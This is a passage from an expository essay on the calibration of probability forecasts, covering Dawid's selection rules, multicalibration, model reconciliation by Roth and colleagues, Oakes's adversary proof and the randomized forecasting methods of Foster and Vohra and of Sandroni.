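Often the forecaster gave only the 5% figures, and the tester recognises the common cause afterwards. The comment then recommends keeping one question from each connected group and discarding the rest. This prevents the tester from counting one downturn as 70 separate mistakes, but it may leave too few questions to learn anything from. Spreading the companies over different credences doesn't help either. If a forecaster gives four companies credences of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and all four fail in a downturn, each credence has only one company, but the tester still can't treat the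 four failures as independent evidence of a general bias.

Some surveys use a set of questions to draw a person's calibration curve and then correct the person's later credences. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded that such surveys are useless unless one properly accounts for the connections between the questions.

Seidenfeld's condition is harder to meet than it seems, even for a long quiz on unrelated subjects, so "useless" may not be as overstated as it sounds. The condition depends on whether the person giving the credences treats the answers as connected, and people who doubt their own judgment can connect answers on unrelated subjects. Credences in single statements don't reveal such connections. To find them, a tester would have to ask how the person's credence in one statement would change on learning that another was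 true. For 100 statements there are 4,950 pairs, and checking pairs is not always enough, since three statements can be connected even if any two of them are independent.

### Statements and their negations

The tester also has to decide how to word each statement. A person with a credence of 0.7 in rain has a credence of 0.3 in no rain, so the tester could count either statement or both.

For most credences, counting each statement's negation as well makes little difference. Suppose 11 out of 20 statements with a credence of 0.7 are true. Their negations have a credence of 0.3, and 9 out of 20 of those are true. The gap is 0.15 either way, so counting all 40 statements leaves the calibration error unchanged.

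A credence of 0.5 is different, because a statement and its negation fall in the same group. Exactly one of them is true, so if the tester counts both, half of the statements at 0.5 will always be true, however foolish the credences were. For example, someone who gives each weekly lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning, and loses every time, will still be perfectly calibrated by this count.

If the tester counts only one statement from each pair, the result depends on the wording. None of the lottery player's 52 statements is true if they are worded "this ticket will win", and all 52 are true if they are worded "this ticket will lose". The tester could avoid choosing a wording arbitrarily by tossing a coin each week, but the result would then be uninformative, because about half of the statements would be true for any player.

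A better rule might be to use the more specific statement, such as "this ticket will win" or "this candidate will win the election". This helps with lotteries and ten-candidate elections, but not with heads and tails. In general, it is hard to define "more specific" except as "less probable before one looks at the details", which requires another probability. Some tests do have a natural wording. In a two-answer quiz, people choose an answer before stating their confidence in it. If 60% of the answers they mark as 50% guesses are correct, they knew more than they thought.

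We can also show that the lottery player is miscalibrated by counting both statements but grouping those about winning separately from those about losing, as van Fraassen did with rain and hail. The player's credence of 0.5 is then 0.5 too high for winning and 0.5 too low for losing. So the rule that a 50% group is always calibrated holds only if nobody divides the group.

### Whether varied questions are enough

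Most people who test calibration don't write lists about the digits of one number, and they might reply that the verdict is fair enough if someone other than the forecaster chooses a varied set of questions before anyone knows the answers. *What is calibration?* largely accepts this defence for ordinary practice, because people often turn a feeling of confidence into a number badly. Someone who says 0.5 whenever an outcome seems one-third likely will give 0.5 to each of three equally likely outcomes, only one of which can happen, so their credences will add up to 1.5. On a varied set of questions, about a third of the statements they give 0.5 will be true, and they can learn to say 1/3 instead.

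Fixing the questions in advance also prevents forecasters from cheating by adding easy ones. The forecaster with 11 truths out of 20 at 0.7 could add 10 certain truths, such as that the sun will rise on each of ten given mornings, and pretend to have a credence of 0.7 in each. The record would then have 21 truths out of 30, which is exactly 70%. A fixed list leaves fewer chances to feign doubt in this way, though it may also contain some easy questions.

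Asking about varied topics makes it less likely that one event will settle a large share of the questions, but it can't rule this out. A pandemic, for example, could settle many questions about oil prices, air travel, elections and unemployment. A tester can reduce this risk by asking questions over many years, but that takes much longer than writing more questions.

The harder problem is that even when the questions are independent, the verdict depends on the mix of subjects. Suppose the forecaster with 11 truths out of 20 was right about 7 of the 8 statements on snow and 4 of the 12 on other subjects, and continues at these rates. On a list of 300 statements at 0.7, of which 200 are about snow, about 69% will be true, and the forecaster will look almost perfectly calibrated. If only 100 are about snow, about 51% will be true, and the forecaster will look badly overconfident. Both lists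 are varied, and someone could have fixed either in advance. *What is calibration?* points out that there is no natural probability distribution over statements, so there is no correct proportion of statements about snow.

In some fields the work itself determines the proportion. A television forecaster has to issue a forecast every evening, so the days of the year form an obvious list that nobody chose to make the forecaster look good or bad. A hospital can likewise use all the patients it treated. The reply is convincing in these fields, at least for people who want to know how far they can rely on next year's forecasts and who expect next year's cases to be similar. Comparing two forecasters on one list is also reasonable, provided one remembers that another list might reverse their order. No such list exists for a person's beliefs in general, which range from the size of cities to the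 chance of a war, just as psychologists found no complete list of general knowledge from which to draw their quiz questions.

A tester who distrusts groups that mix subjects can check calibration on snow and on the other subjects separately, and the forecaster in the example would fail both tests. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that making predictions for many people at once reduces the reference class problem, because statistical methods can then work on many predictions together, but that purely statistical methods cannot solve the problem for one individual. Jolie's doctors could have used such methods to improve their estimates for their patients as a whole without learning which frequency was right for Jolie.

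## Requiring agreement with frequencies in many groups at once

A tester who distrusts one way of grouping forecasts can try another, but a forecaster who fails can always reply that a different grouping would have been fairer. One way to settle this is to require the forecasts to agree with the frequency of rain in many groups at once, such as days in December, days with a west wind and days after a storm. Each forecast is then tested as part of every group its day belongs to.

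The tester can't require this agreement in every possible group. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that for any imperfect predictor, one can define a group that contains only its mistakes. For a rain forecaster, one such group is the wet days on which the forecast was below 100%. It rained on all of them, so the forecasts were too low. Only forecasters who are certain and right every time are calibrated in every group. The requirement therefore needs a limit, and the obvious one is to include only groups that people can pick out without knowing the outcomes.

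### Selection rules

Dawid arrives at this limit in stages. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, because it rains on half of the days. If the tester looks only at every second day, it rains on all or none of them, and the forecaster fails. But a tester who picks days only by date will miss patterns that depend on earlier weather, so Dawid also lets the tester use everything the forecaster knew at the time. One of his examples is the group of Tuesdays that follow two rainy days.

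An instruction of this kind is a *selection rule*. Each day, before the outcome, it takes the available information and returns 1 (count this day) or 0 (leave it out). Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the rule's answer for day *i*, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> the forecast and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> the outcome. The forecaster passes if

(Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> → 0

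as the number of selected days grows without limit. In other words, the share of wet days and the average forecast must come together on the selected days.

Von Mises used similar rules to define a kollektiv, but he required the same limiting frequency in every selection. Dawid allows the forecast to change daily, so the frequency can differ between selections, and the days need not resemble repeated throws of a die.

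The requirement seems fair, because coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast are certain that they will pass. If they fail, an event to which they gave probability 0 has happened. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid (2004) treats this as a way of falsifying a whole system of probabilities, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper. Dawid agrees with de Finetti that no outcome can refute a single forecast, but an endless record can still contradict something the forecaster was certain of.

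Every set of days in an infinite sequence corresponds to some rule, including one that happens to pick out the wet days, so Dawid allowed only *computable* rules, meaning those that a computer program could apply. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), an interviewer calls this restriction a valid replacement, for infinite sequences, for specifying the rule in advance. Computable rules can also be put in a numbered list, since all possible programs can be listed. A forecaster who is certain of passing the test for each rule on the list is also certain of passing them all.

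### Why forecasters who pass must agree

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that if two sequences of forecasts both meet this standard, the difference between their forecasts for the same day tends to 0. The result applies to forecasts that a program could produce from the available information.

One can see why by supposing the opposite. Ann and Ben both forecast rain, and on infinitely many days Ann's forecast is more than 0.1 above Ben's. A program can work out both forecasts the evening before, so "select the days on which Ann is more than 0.1 above Ben" is a permitted rule. On those days Ann's average forecast is always more than 0.1 above Ben's. The share of wet days can't approach both averages, so at least one forecaster fails the requirement. The same argument works for any gap, however small, and for days on which Ben is higher.

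Dawid concluded that one can consider the agreed values "correct objective probability forecasts" for that sequence of outcomes. They are objective in the sense that they don't depend on who is forecasting. A follower of de Finetti and a believer in chance could start from very different opinions, but if both pass, they end up with the same numbers. This agreement does not make the numbers chances. Dawid says nobody should judge his forecasts by how well they estimate objective risks to individuals, because "there are no such things!"

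The agreed numbers also depend on what the forecasters know. Suppose one forecaster knows only when it rained in the past, and another also knows the wind. On the days when the first says 0.4, the second might say 0.1 half the time and 0.7 the other half. Both can be correct for the information they have. It would be unfair to test the first forecaster with a rule that uses the wind, so the argument about Ann and Ben does not apply. But if both pass their own tests, the second forecaster's numbers on those days must average 0.4 in the long run.

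With enough information, the correct forecasts might all be 0 or 1. A person can therefore believe that the weather is deterministic and still regard 0.4 as the correct forecast for people who know only about past rain. The best prediction *p*\*(*x*) similarly depended on a list of features, but Dawid does not have to assume that the days come from a fixed distribution.

### The cost of using infinite sequences

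The agreement holds only in the limit, so the forecasts on any finite number of days do not affect it. A forecaster who passes every rule would still pass after replacing the next thousand forecasts with arbitrary numbers. Dawid accepts that the theory therefore cannot give any single person a definite risk.

Two sets of forecasts can even differ on every occasion when no test can separate them. Suppose two people both treat the tosses of a coin as independent. One gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, and the other gives 0.5 + 0.4/*i* on toss *i*, which is 0.9 on the first toss, 0.7 on the second and about 0.63 on the third. The squares of the differences add up to about 0.26. By a theorem that Dawid cites, whenever this total is finite the two people are certain of exactly the same events, so any record that discredits one of them also discredits the other. Dawid considers this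 harmless in practice because their predictions eventually become almost identical, but the difference matters to someone who has to bet on the first toss.

There is no guaranteed way to find the agreed numbers either. Dawid reports that no computable procedure finds them for every sequence, and that for some sequences no forecasts pass. Any given computer program would fail if, for example, it rained on exactly those days when the program gave rain less than a 50% chance. If there were infinitely many such days, a rule that selected them would pick only rainy days. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* describes a forecasting scheme that passes the checks for any countable list of selection rules on every infinite sequence, but such a scheme can pass without any knowledge of the weather.

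Höltgen objects to defining calibration on infinite sequences, and adds that Dawid assumes the averages converge, which would presuppose the objective frequencies that the theory is meant to supply. The first objection is fair, since nobody has an infinite record, but the second seems mistaken. Dawid requires the difference between the average forecast and the share of wet days to approach zero, but neither has to converge by itself. Suppose dry and wet spells alternate, each twice as long as the one before. The share of wet days then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, but a forecaster who has noticed the pattern and forecasts 0 or 1 accordingly still meets Dawid's requirement.

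### Multicalibration

Computable rules are also too demanding for people with limited time. A program can calculate the digits of pi and select the places that contain a 7. Someone who gives every place a 0.1 credence of containing a 7 fails this rule completely, although 0.1 is sensible for a person who can't do the calculation.

In 2018 the computer scientist Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a version for finite data and limited computing, called *multicalibration*. The tester writes down a list of groups, which may overlap. In each group, among the cases with a forecast of *v*, the share with the outcome must be close to *v*. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* uses a looser condition, which only compares averages. A model is consistent with a group *S*, up to a tolerance ε, if

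| E[*f*(*x*) | *x* in *S*] − E[*y* | *x* in *S*] | ≤ ε,

where *f*(*x*) is the model's forecast for a case with features *x*.

Gopalan and Hu give the example of a medical model that is calibrated for patients in general but not for a small group with a particular medical history. Suppose the model assigns 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a disease, and 300 of them develop it. If 50 of the patients have that history and 30 of those fall ill, their rate is 60%, while the rate among the other 950 is about 28%. Anyone who doesn't separate the two groups would see no error. A multicalibrated model would have to assign them different risks, provided that the history is on the list of groups for which calibration is required.

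Adding groups can determine a forecast completely or leave it open. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* quotes a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Among the spectators, 9 of the 10 former boy scouts paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the group, and the paper presents this as a case where we have no basis for choosing which group to use.

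In fact, the three figures together imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only 10 people paid, so one of them must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Any credences that add up to the right total in all three groups must therefore assign 1 to his having paid. If 20 people had paid instead of 10, the credence that he paid could be anything from 0 to 1 and all three totals could still be right.

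### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Another way to state the requirement, which Gopalan and Hu trace to work by Dwork and colleagues in 2021, compares real outcomes with simulated ones. For each day in a list of real days with forecasts, the toss of a weighted coin gives a simulated outcome, so that a day with a forecast of 0.7 comes up "wet" with a probability of 0.7. A *test* takes a day's features, its forecast and an outcome, and returns yes or no. The forecasts have *outcome indistinguishability* if no test in a given family returns yes noticeably more often for the real outcomes than for the simulated ones.

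Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. The test "was it wet?" returns yes 70 times for the real outcomes and about 70 times for the simulated ones, so it doesn't distinguish them. But if the wind was from the west on 40 of the days and it rained on 36 of those, the test "was it wet with a west wind?" returns yes 36 times for the real outcomes and only about 28 times for the simulated ones, so the forecaster has missed a connection between wind and rain.

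Outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multicalibration if the tests can use only the forecast, the outcome and which of the listed groups a case belongs to. Dwork and colleagues also considered more powerful tests that can inspect how the forecaster works.

This definition does not require a true probability between 0 and 1. Even if the outcomes are completely settled, as the digits of pi are, a credence of 0.1 that a digit is 7 can pass if the tests cannot do enough computing to tell the real pattern of 7s from throws of a ten-sided die. A test that calculates the digits would detect the difference. Someone still has to decide how much computing to allow the tests, just as someone earlier had to decide how much to allow an ideally rational thinker. But at least the choice is now explicit, and a credence can have no error for one family of tests and a large error for another.

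### Reconciling two models

Two multicalibrated models can be consistent with the frequencies in the same long list of groups and still give many of the same people different probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein noticed in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023) that the people on whom the models disagree form a group that was missing from the list.

Suppose two models predict who will develop an illness. For one tenth of the population, the first model gives everyone a probability of 0.2 and the second gives everyone 0.6. Half of these people develop the illness, so the first model's forecasts are too low by 0.3 and the second's are too high by 0.1. The procedure corrects the larger error first, by adding 0.3 to the first model's forecasts for this group.

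The correction reduces the first model's mean squared error, the average of (*f* − *y*)², by the group's share of the population times the square of the gap. This is because adding Δ to every forecast in a group lowers the group's mean squared error by

2Δ × E[*y* − *f*] − Δ².

The average of *y* − *f* in the group is the gap. If Δ equals the gap, the reduction is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². In the example, the reduction is 0.3² = 0.09 within the tenth and 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 over the whole population.

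The full procedure has four steps:

1. Find the people whose two forecasts differ by more than a chosen amount ε. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share α of the population.
2. Divide them into those for whom the first model is higher and those for whom the second is higher.
3. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the frequency. Choose the model and group for which share × gap² is largest.
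4. Shift that model's forecasts in that group by the gap, and return to step 1.

If ε and α are both 0.05, the two models in the example still disagree after the first correction, because the first now predicts 0.5 and the second 0.6. The second correction lowers the second model's prediction to 0.5, which reduces that model's mean squared error by 0.001. The procedure then stops if the models agree about nearly everyone else.

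The procedure always stops, because each correction reduces one model's mean squared error by at least a fixed amount, and that error can't fall below 0. As long as the procedure continues, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population. The models' averages in that group are at least ε apart, so the frequency there must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting that model would reduce its mean squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Roth and colleagues round each correction to a grid of values, which at worst halves the reduction. If both models start with a mean squared error of 0.25, there can be at most 64,000 steps with these settings, although the example needed only two.

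### The data the procedure needs

The corrections must use cases that nobody used to build either model. A model that had memorised the outcomes of its training cases would look perfect on them, so any disagreement would count against the other model. The cases should also be drawn independently from the population to which people will apply the models.

The number of cases needed does not depend on how complicated the models are or how detailed each person's records are. Roth and colleagues say the result would be the same if the records included the position of every molecule in a person's body. This is surprising because a method with that much detail could usually find patterns that are only luck. Here, the rounding and the limit on the number of steps together restrict how many different models the method could produce. With enough data, luck is unlikely to make any of them look much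 better than it is.

To agree on all but a share α of the population, the models need roughly 1/α² times as many cases as it takes to estimate the frequency in one group of that size, or 400 times as many when α is 5%. This number can be reduced with techniques for reusing the same cases at several steps, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues applied to multicalibration in 2018. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* estimates that about 34,000 cases would be enough for two fairly good models to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of people, though this leaves out constant factors.

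Roth and colleagues also consider what happens when someone proposes a third or fourth model. They suggest attaching a fixed set of data to a model and letting anyone challenge it by naming a group. If the group is large and the model's average there is clearly wrong, the model is corrected. Otherwise the challenge fails. The same data can be used for a very large number of challenges, because each successful one reduces the model's error and the total error is limited.

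### Disagreement about many people and about one

In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Roth and Tolbert rely on this procedure to argue that the reference class problem is less serious for many predictions than for one. They illustrate the problem with a hospital that uses predicted readmissions to decide which patients will get home visits from nurses. If two models were equally well supported but disagreed about many patients, the hospital would have no good reason to send nurses to one set of patients rather than the other.

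Roth and Tolbert reply that the hospital can never be stuck in this position if it has enough data. If two models disagree about many patients, the hospital can find a large group on which at least one of them is wrong, and can improve that model. The argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on individual patients having true probabilities. But the hospital has to be willing to change the models. Researchers do find equally accurate models that disagree a lot, and Roth and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of choosing among models of one fixed type. A corrected model may no longer be of that type.

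### Who chooses the groups

The hospital's procedure finds groups only where the two models differ. For multicalibration, someone has to list the groups. Gopalan and Hu say that the available data and computing power dictate which groups to consider, but these only limit how long the list can be, and don't determine whether it should include postcodes or family histories.

Lily Hu objects to a view many writers hold in the debate about fairness, that if risk scores are calibrated within racial groups, a given score "means the same thing" for members of each group. Hu argues that real people belong to many groups at once, and that defenders of this view assume, without argument, that their chosen groups are the ones that count. Suppose a score of 0.4 is calibrated among both black and white defendants, but 60% of defendants under 21 with that score reoffend. A judge with a 20-year-old defendant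 who scores 0.4 can't conclude from calibration by race that 0.4 is the right credence. Multicalibration partly answers this objection by also requiring calibration within age groups, and within combinations of age and race, but it will always leave some groups out.

Dawid suggests that for some purposes the law could choose which characteristics a forecast should take into account. In parole assessments, more detailed information could in principle make a forecast more precise, but it also makes agreement with frequencies harder to achieve. A statute could name a few characteristics to consider, and prisoners could appeal if it left out something relevant to their case. This is a reasonable way to run a parole system, but it makes the forecast correct relative to a list that legislators chose, and another legislature could choose a different one.

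Small groups also get little protection. Roth and colleagues allow the squared gap between forecast and frequency in a group to be as large as a fixed tolerance divided by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.001, the gap can be up to 0.1 in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, about 0.32 in one that makes up a hundredth, and 1 in one that makes up a thousandth, where any forecast would be acceptable. They chose this scale because it matches how precisely one can estimate each frequency from data. A stricter standard for people with a rare condition would require more data about them.

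### Agreement without truth

Roth and colleagues state that their procedure guarantees that two models will agree, but not that they will be correct. No record of the weather could distinguish a world in which every day has a 1/2 probability of rain from one in which God picked the wet days at random before the start of time. Two models that predict a 1/2 probability every day agree in both worlds, so the procedure would stop immediately.

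The agreed number can also be wrong in ways that data could reveal. Suppose that half the people in the tenth of the population from the earlier example smoke, and that the illness occurs in 80% of the smokers and 20% of the non-smokers. After the two corrections, both models give everyone in this group 0.5. That is 0.3 too low for the smokers and 0.3 too high for the non-smokers, but the procedure stops because the models agree. It would start again only if someone proposed a model that took smoking into account, or contested the forecasts for smokers.

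The first correction made the prediction for non-smokers worse, raising it from the first model's 0.2, which was exactly their frequency, to 0.5. Roth and colleagues say that the updates "always move towards truth", which is true of the average squared error over the population but not of the prediction for every person in it.

Roth and colleagues discuss the complaint of a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. He has little reason to be impressed that the models agree about everyone else. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But there are few enough people like him that an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is more favourable. This is sensible, but it helps only people whose forecasts are visibly in dispute. The non-smokers' cases would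 not go to the panel, because both models give them the same wrong number.

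## What passing a frequency test shows

A forecaster's credences may agree with the frequencies in every group that anyone checks. We can safely conclude from this that the forecaster knows something about the weather only if people who know nothing about it would fail the same checks.

### Why coherent forecasters expect to pass

In 1982 Dawid proved a theorem about coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Let Π be such a forecaster's whole system of credences, covering every possible course of the weather. The forecast for day *i* is

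*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = Π(rain on day *i* | everything known the day before).

Let *y*<sub>*i*</sub> be the outcome, and let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 on days that a selection rule picks and 0 on other days. For any rule that goes on picking days forever, the theorem is

Π( Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> → 0 ) = 1.

The forecaster is certain that the gap between the average forecast and the share of wet days will shrink towards zero as more days are selected. If the rule picks the days with a forecast close to 0.7, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 70% of them in the long run.

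A forecaster who says 0.7 for one day gives a probability of 0.7 to a difference *y* − *p* of 0.3, and a probability of 0.3 to a difference of −0.7, so the expected difference is 0. This holds whatever the weather has been, because the forecast already takes the past into account. The variance of each difference is at most 1/4, so the average over *n* selected days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√*n*), even if the days are not independent. That limit is 0.05 for 100 days and 0.005 for 10,000.

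Dawid had to prove slightly more, because an average that is probably small on any given late date might still move away from 0 again and again. He divided each selected day's difference by the number of days selected so far and added up the results. The expected square of this sum never exceeds ¼(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. By a standard theorem, such a sum converges, which it can do only if the average difference goes to 0.

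The theorem applies even to a forecaster whose beliefs are unreasonable. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent, and therefore certain of being perfectly calibrated, but Kadane would not expect them to stay certain for many days once they saw the actual weather.

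### Why the theorem troubled Dawid

Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature and gives a 50% probability that tomorrow's maximum in Denver will be above it, and the maximum turns out to be above it on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster has to regard these results as tosses of a fair coin, and a run of heads is no evidence about the next toss of a fair coin. The forecaster's 50% for tomorrow already takes the whole record into account, so changing it to 80% because of the record would give one event two probabilities on the same information. Most people would say that the forecaster should start naming higher temperatures, but Dawid concluded that people who recalibrate forecasts of this kind are incoherent.

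Dawid also thought the theorem conflicted with Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that one should not give a probability of 0 to anything that could happen. He was willing to make exceptions for events such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board. But poor calibration is common, and coherence requires forecasters to be certain of avoiding it, although no realistic forecaster is. Dawid wrote that his confidence in the "universal applicability of the theory of coherence" was shaken.

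He advised forecasters to treat their own credences as they would treat a computer program for medical diagnosis, and to use them only until they clearly conflict with the facts. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not produce better calibration.

Kadane replied that nobody could have the system of credences that the theorem describes. A forecaster would have to list in advance all the data and new theories of meteorology that might ever appear, decide how each would affect every later forecast, and never forget anything. Someone who had done this would already have decided how to respond to a bad record, and would have no obvious reason to change the plan when one arrived. This is a good defence of coherence as an ideal, but it is less help to the actual forecasters Dawid was advising, who have not made such a plan and still need to know what to do about a bad record.

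### An opponent who always wins

The conflict would disappear if some coherent system of credences were calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, because its owner's certainty would then be justified. Dawid doubted that such a system exists but thought it possible. Three years later, Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no such system exists.

In the simplest proof, an opponent controls the weather and reads each forecast before acting. The opponent makes it rain if the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise.

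1. It rains on all the days with a forecast below 0.5, so each of those forecasts is too low by more than 0.5.
2. It never rains on the other days, so each of those forecasts is too high by at least 0.5.
3. In every group of equal forecasts, the gap between forecast and frequency is therefore at least 0.5, and so is the expected calibration error.

Even a forecaster who knows exactly what the opponent is doing will fail, because announcing a number makes it wrong. Oakes's own example uses an opponent who acts partly at random. If the forecast *x* is 0.5 or less, the chance of rain is *x* + 0.5, and if *x* is higher, the chance is 1 − *x*. So it rains on about 80% of the days when the forecast is 0.3, and on about 30% of the days when it is 0.7.

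The proof works even though real weather does not depend on the forecast. If a method's forecasts depend only on past weather, one can work out in advance a sequence on which it will fail. Suppose a forecaster announces (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* wet days out of *n*. This is the coherent forecast for someone who thinks every day has the same unknown probability of rain and starts by regarding all values as equally likely. To build the bad sequence, one makes a day wet if its forecast is below 1/2 and dry otherwise. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first day is dry. The next is 1/3, so the second day is wet. The forecasts continue 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, as dry and wet days alternate. It rains on half of the days and the forecasts approach 1/2, so the overall averages agree, but it rains after every forecast below 1/2 and never after a forecast of exactly 1/2.

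Dawid thought that the sequences on which all computable methods fail are rare in one sense, because every coherent forecaster whose forecasts a computer could produce gives them a total probability of 0. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, the philosopher Gordon Belot uses topology to measure rarity instead. Two players write an endless weather record, taking turns to add as many days as they like. Player 1 wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the whole record, and Player 2 wants the opposite.

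On each turn, Player 2 chooses the weather as the opponent did until the forecasts below 0.5 are, on average, at least 0.25 too low or the others are at least 0.25 too high. Player 1 can reduce these average errors on his next turn, but Player 2 can always raise them again, so they never settle at zero. A set of sequences is *meagre*, topologists' term for negligibly small, when Player 2 has a strategy that always keeps the record out of it. The set of sequences on which any given method is calibrated is therefore meagre.

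Belot concludes that if rationality requires coherence, it requires people to be certain of succeeding at a task even when they know that success is rare. This sounds worse than it is, because success is rare only in a topological sense. Player 2 could just as easily add wet days until it had rained on 99% of all days so far, and on her next turn add dry days until it had rained on only 1%. So it is also typical, in the same sense, for the share of wet days to swing between almost 0 and almost 1 forever, and few people expect weather like that. Still, Belot's result shows how much a coherent forecaster rules out before seeing any evidence.

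### How to pass without knowing anything

The opponent wins by knowing the forecast before choosing the weather. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid losing by choosing forecasts partly at random. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) sets out the rules of this game. Each day the forecaster sets the probability of announcing each possible forecast. The opponent sees these probabilities and everything that happened on earlier days, then chooses the weather. The forecaster then draws the actual forecast. If the opponent could see the draw before choosing the weather, the earlier strategy would still win.

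The economist Luciano Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a very simple version of the method, in which the forecaster only ever says 1/4 or 3/4. The aim is that it should rain on no more than half of the days with a forecast of 1/4, and on at least half of the days with a forecast of 3/4. The forecaster keeps two scores, which both start at 0:

- The *excess*, *E*, changes on days with a forecast of 1/4. It goes up by 1/2 if it rains and down by 1/2 if it stays dry.
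- The *deficit*, *D*, changes on days with a forecast of 3/4. It goes up by 1/2 if it stays dry and down by 1/2 if it rains.

A positive excess means that it has rained too often after forecasts of 1/4, and a positive deficit means that it has not rained often enough after forecasts of 3/4. Each day the forecaster follows three steps:

1. If *D* is 0 or less, say 3/4.
2. Otherwise, if *E* is 0 or less, say 1/4.
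3. If both are positive, say 1/4 with probability *D*/(*D* + *E*) and 3/4 with probability *E*/(*D* + *E*).

The first forecast is therefore 3/4. If the day is dry, *D* becomes 1/2 and the next forecast is 1/4. If it then rains, *E* also becomes 1/2, and the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose the third forecast.

To prove that the method works, add the squares of whichever scores are positive. When the forecaster uses step 1 or 2, the only score that can change is 0 or less and can rise to at most 1/2, so the total grows by at most 1/4. For step 3, suppose that *E* is 3 and *D* is 1, which makes the total 10. The forecaster says 1/4 with probability 1/4 and 3/4 with probability 3/4. These are the possible new totals:

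| | Forecast of 1/4 (probability 1/4) | Forecast of 3/4 (probability 3/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3.5² + 1² = 13.25 | 3² + 0.5² = 9.25 | 10.25 |
| Dry | 2.5² + 1² = 7.25 | 3² + 1.5² = 11.25 | 10.25 |

For any positive scores, the average is the same whether it rains or stays dry, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing the weather. If it rains, the chance of a higher excess adds *DE*/(*D* + *E*) to the average total and the chance of a lower deficit subtracts the same amount, so the total grows by exactly 1/4 on average. If it stays dry, the deficit term adds that amount and the excess term subtracts it.

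After *T* days, the total is therefore at most *T*/4 on average, so the scores are typically no larger than √*T*/2. After 10,000 days this limit is 50, or 0.005 per day, the same as for Dawid's coherent forecaster. But Dawid's forecaster only believes that the gap will shrink in this way, while this method makes it shrink whatever the weather turns out to be.

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, does the same with a finer scale. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and announces only their midpoints. If a midpoint has never been used, or the frequency of rain on the days it was announced lies inside its bin, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, it has rained too often or too seldom after every forecast. It can't have rained too seldom after the lowest forecast or too often after the highest, so two neighbouring midpoints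 must have had too much rain after the lower one and too little after the upper one. The forecaster chooses between these two at random, with the same kind of weights as before.

The proof is also the same, with the edge between the two bins in place of 1/2. With 100 bins, the forecaster might choose at random between 0.695 and 0.705, and the calibration error falls to about 0.005 in the long run. Foster remarks that the opponent knows all but the last digit of the forecast.

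Gupta and Ramdas show that the forecaster doesn't need secrecy if the test is relaxed slightly. The forecaster may announce two neighbouring values, such as 0.25 and 0.35, and the tester counts whichever is closer to the outcome. This is a small concession, much like allowing a forecast of "30%, give or take 5". With ten bins, it guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.06 after 1,000 days, even if the opponent sees everything.

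The only fact about the weather that these methods use is whether it rained after earlier forecasts. They would work equally well for elections or the digits of pi. They don't even require knowing the long-run frequency of rain, which a forecaster who announces that frequency every day has to know.

### Other tests of a single forecaster

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that people who know nothing can also pass any test, however clever, that does not reject the truth. As Pomatto states the theorem, it applies to tests that reach a verdict in a finite time and that, with probability at least 1 − ε, pass someone who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are. For any such test, there is a way of choosing forecasts at random that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence of outcomes, where δ can be as small as one likes.

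In a one-day test, forecasters pass if they say the probability of rain is at least 0.5 and it rains, or less than 0.5 and it stays dry. Someone who knows the true probability and reports it has at least a 50% chance of passing. Someone who knows nothing can toss a coin, say 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and have exactly a 50% chance of passing whatever the weather.

The general proof treats the test as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who picks the weather, possibly at random. If the opponent first had to reveal the probability of each weather sequence, the forecaster could report those probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that moving first is no real disadvantage when both players may randomize, so the forecaster can do almost as well without knowing the opponent's probabilities.

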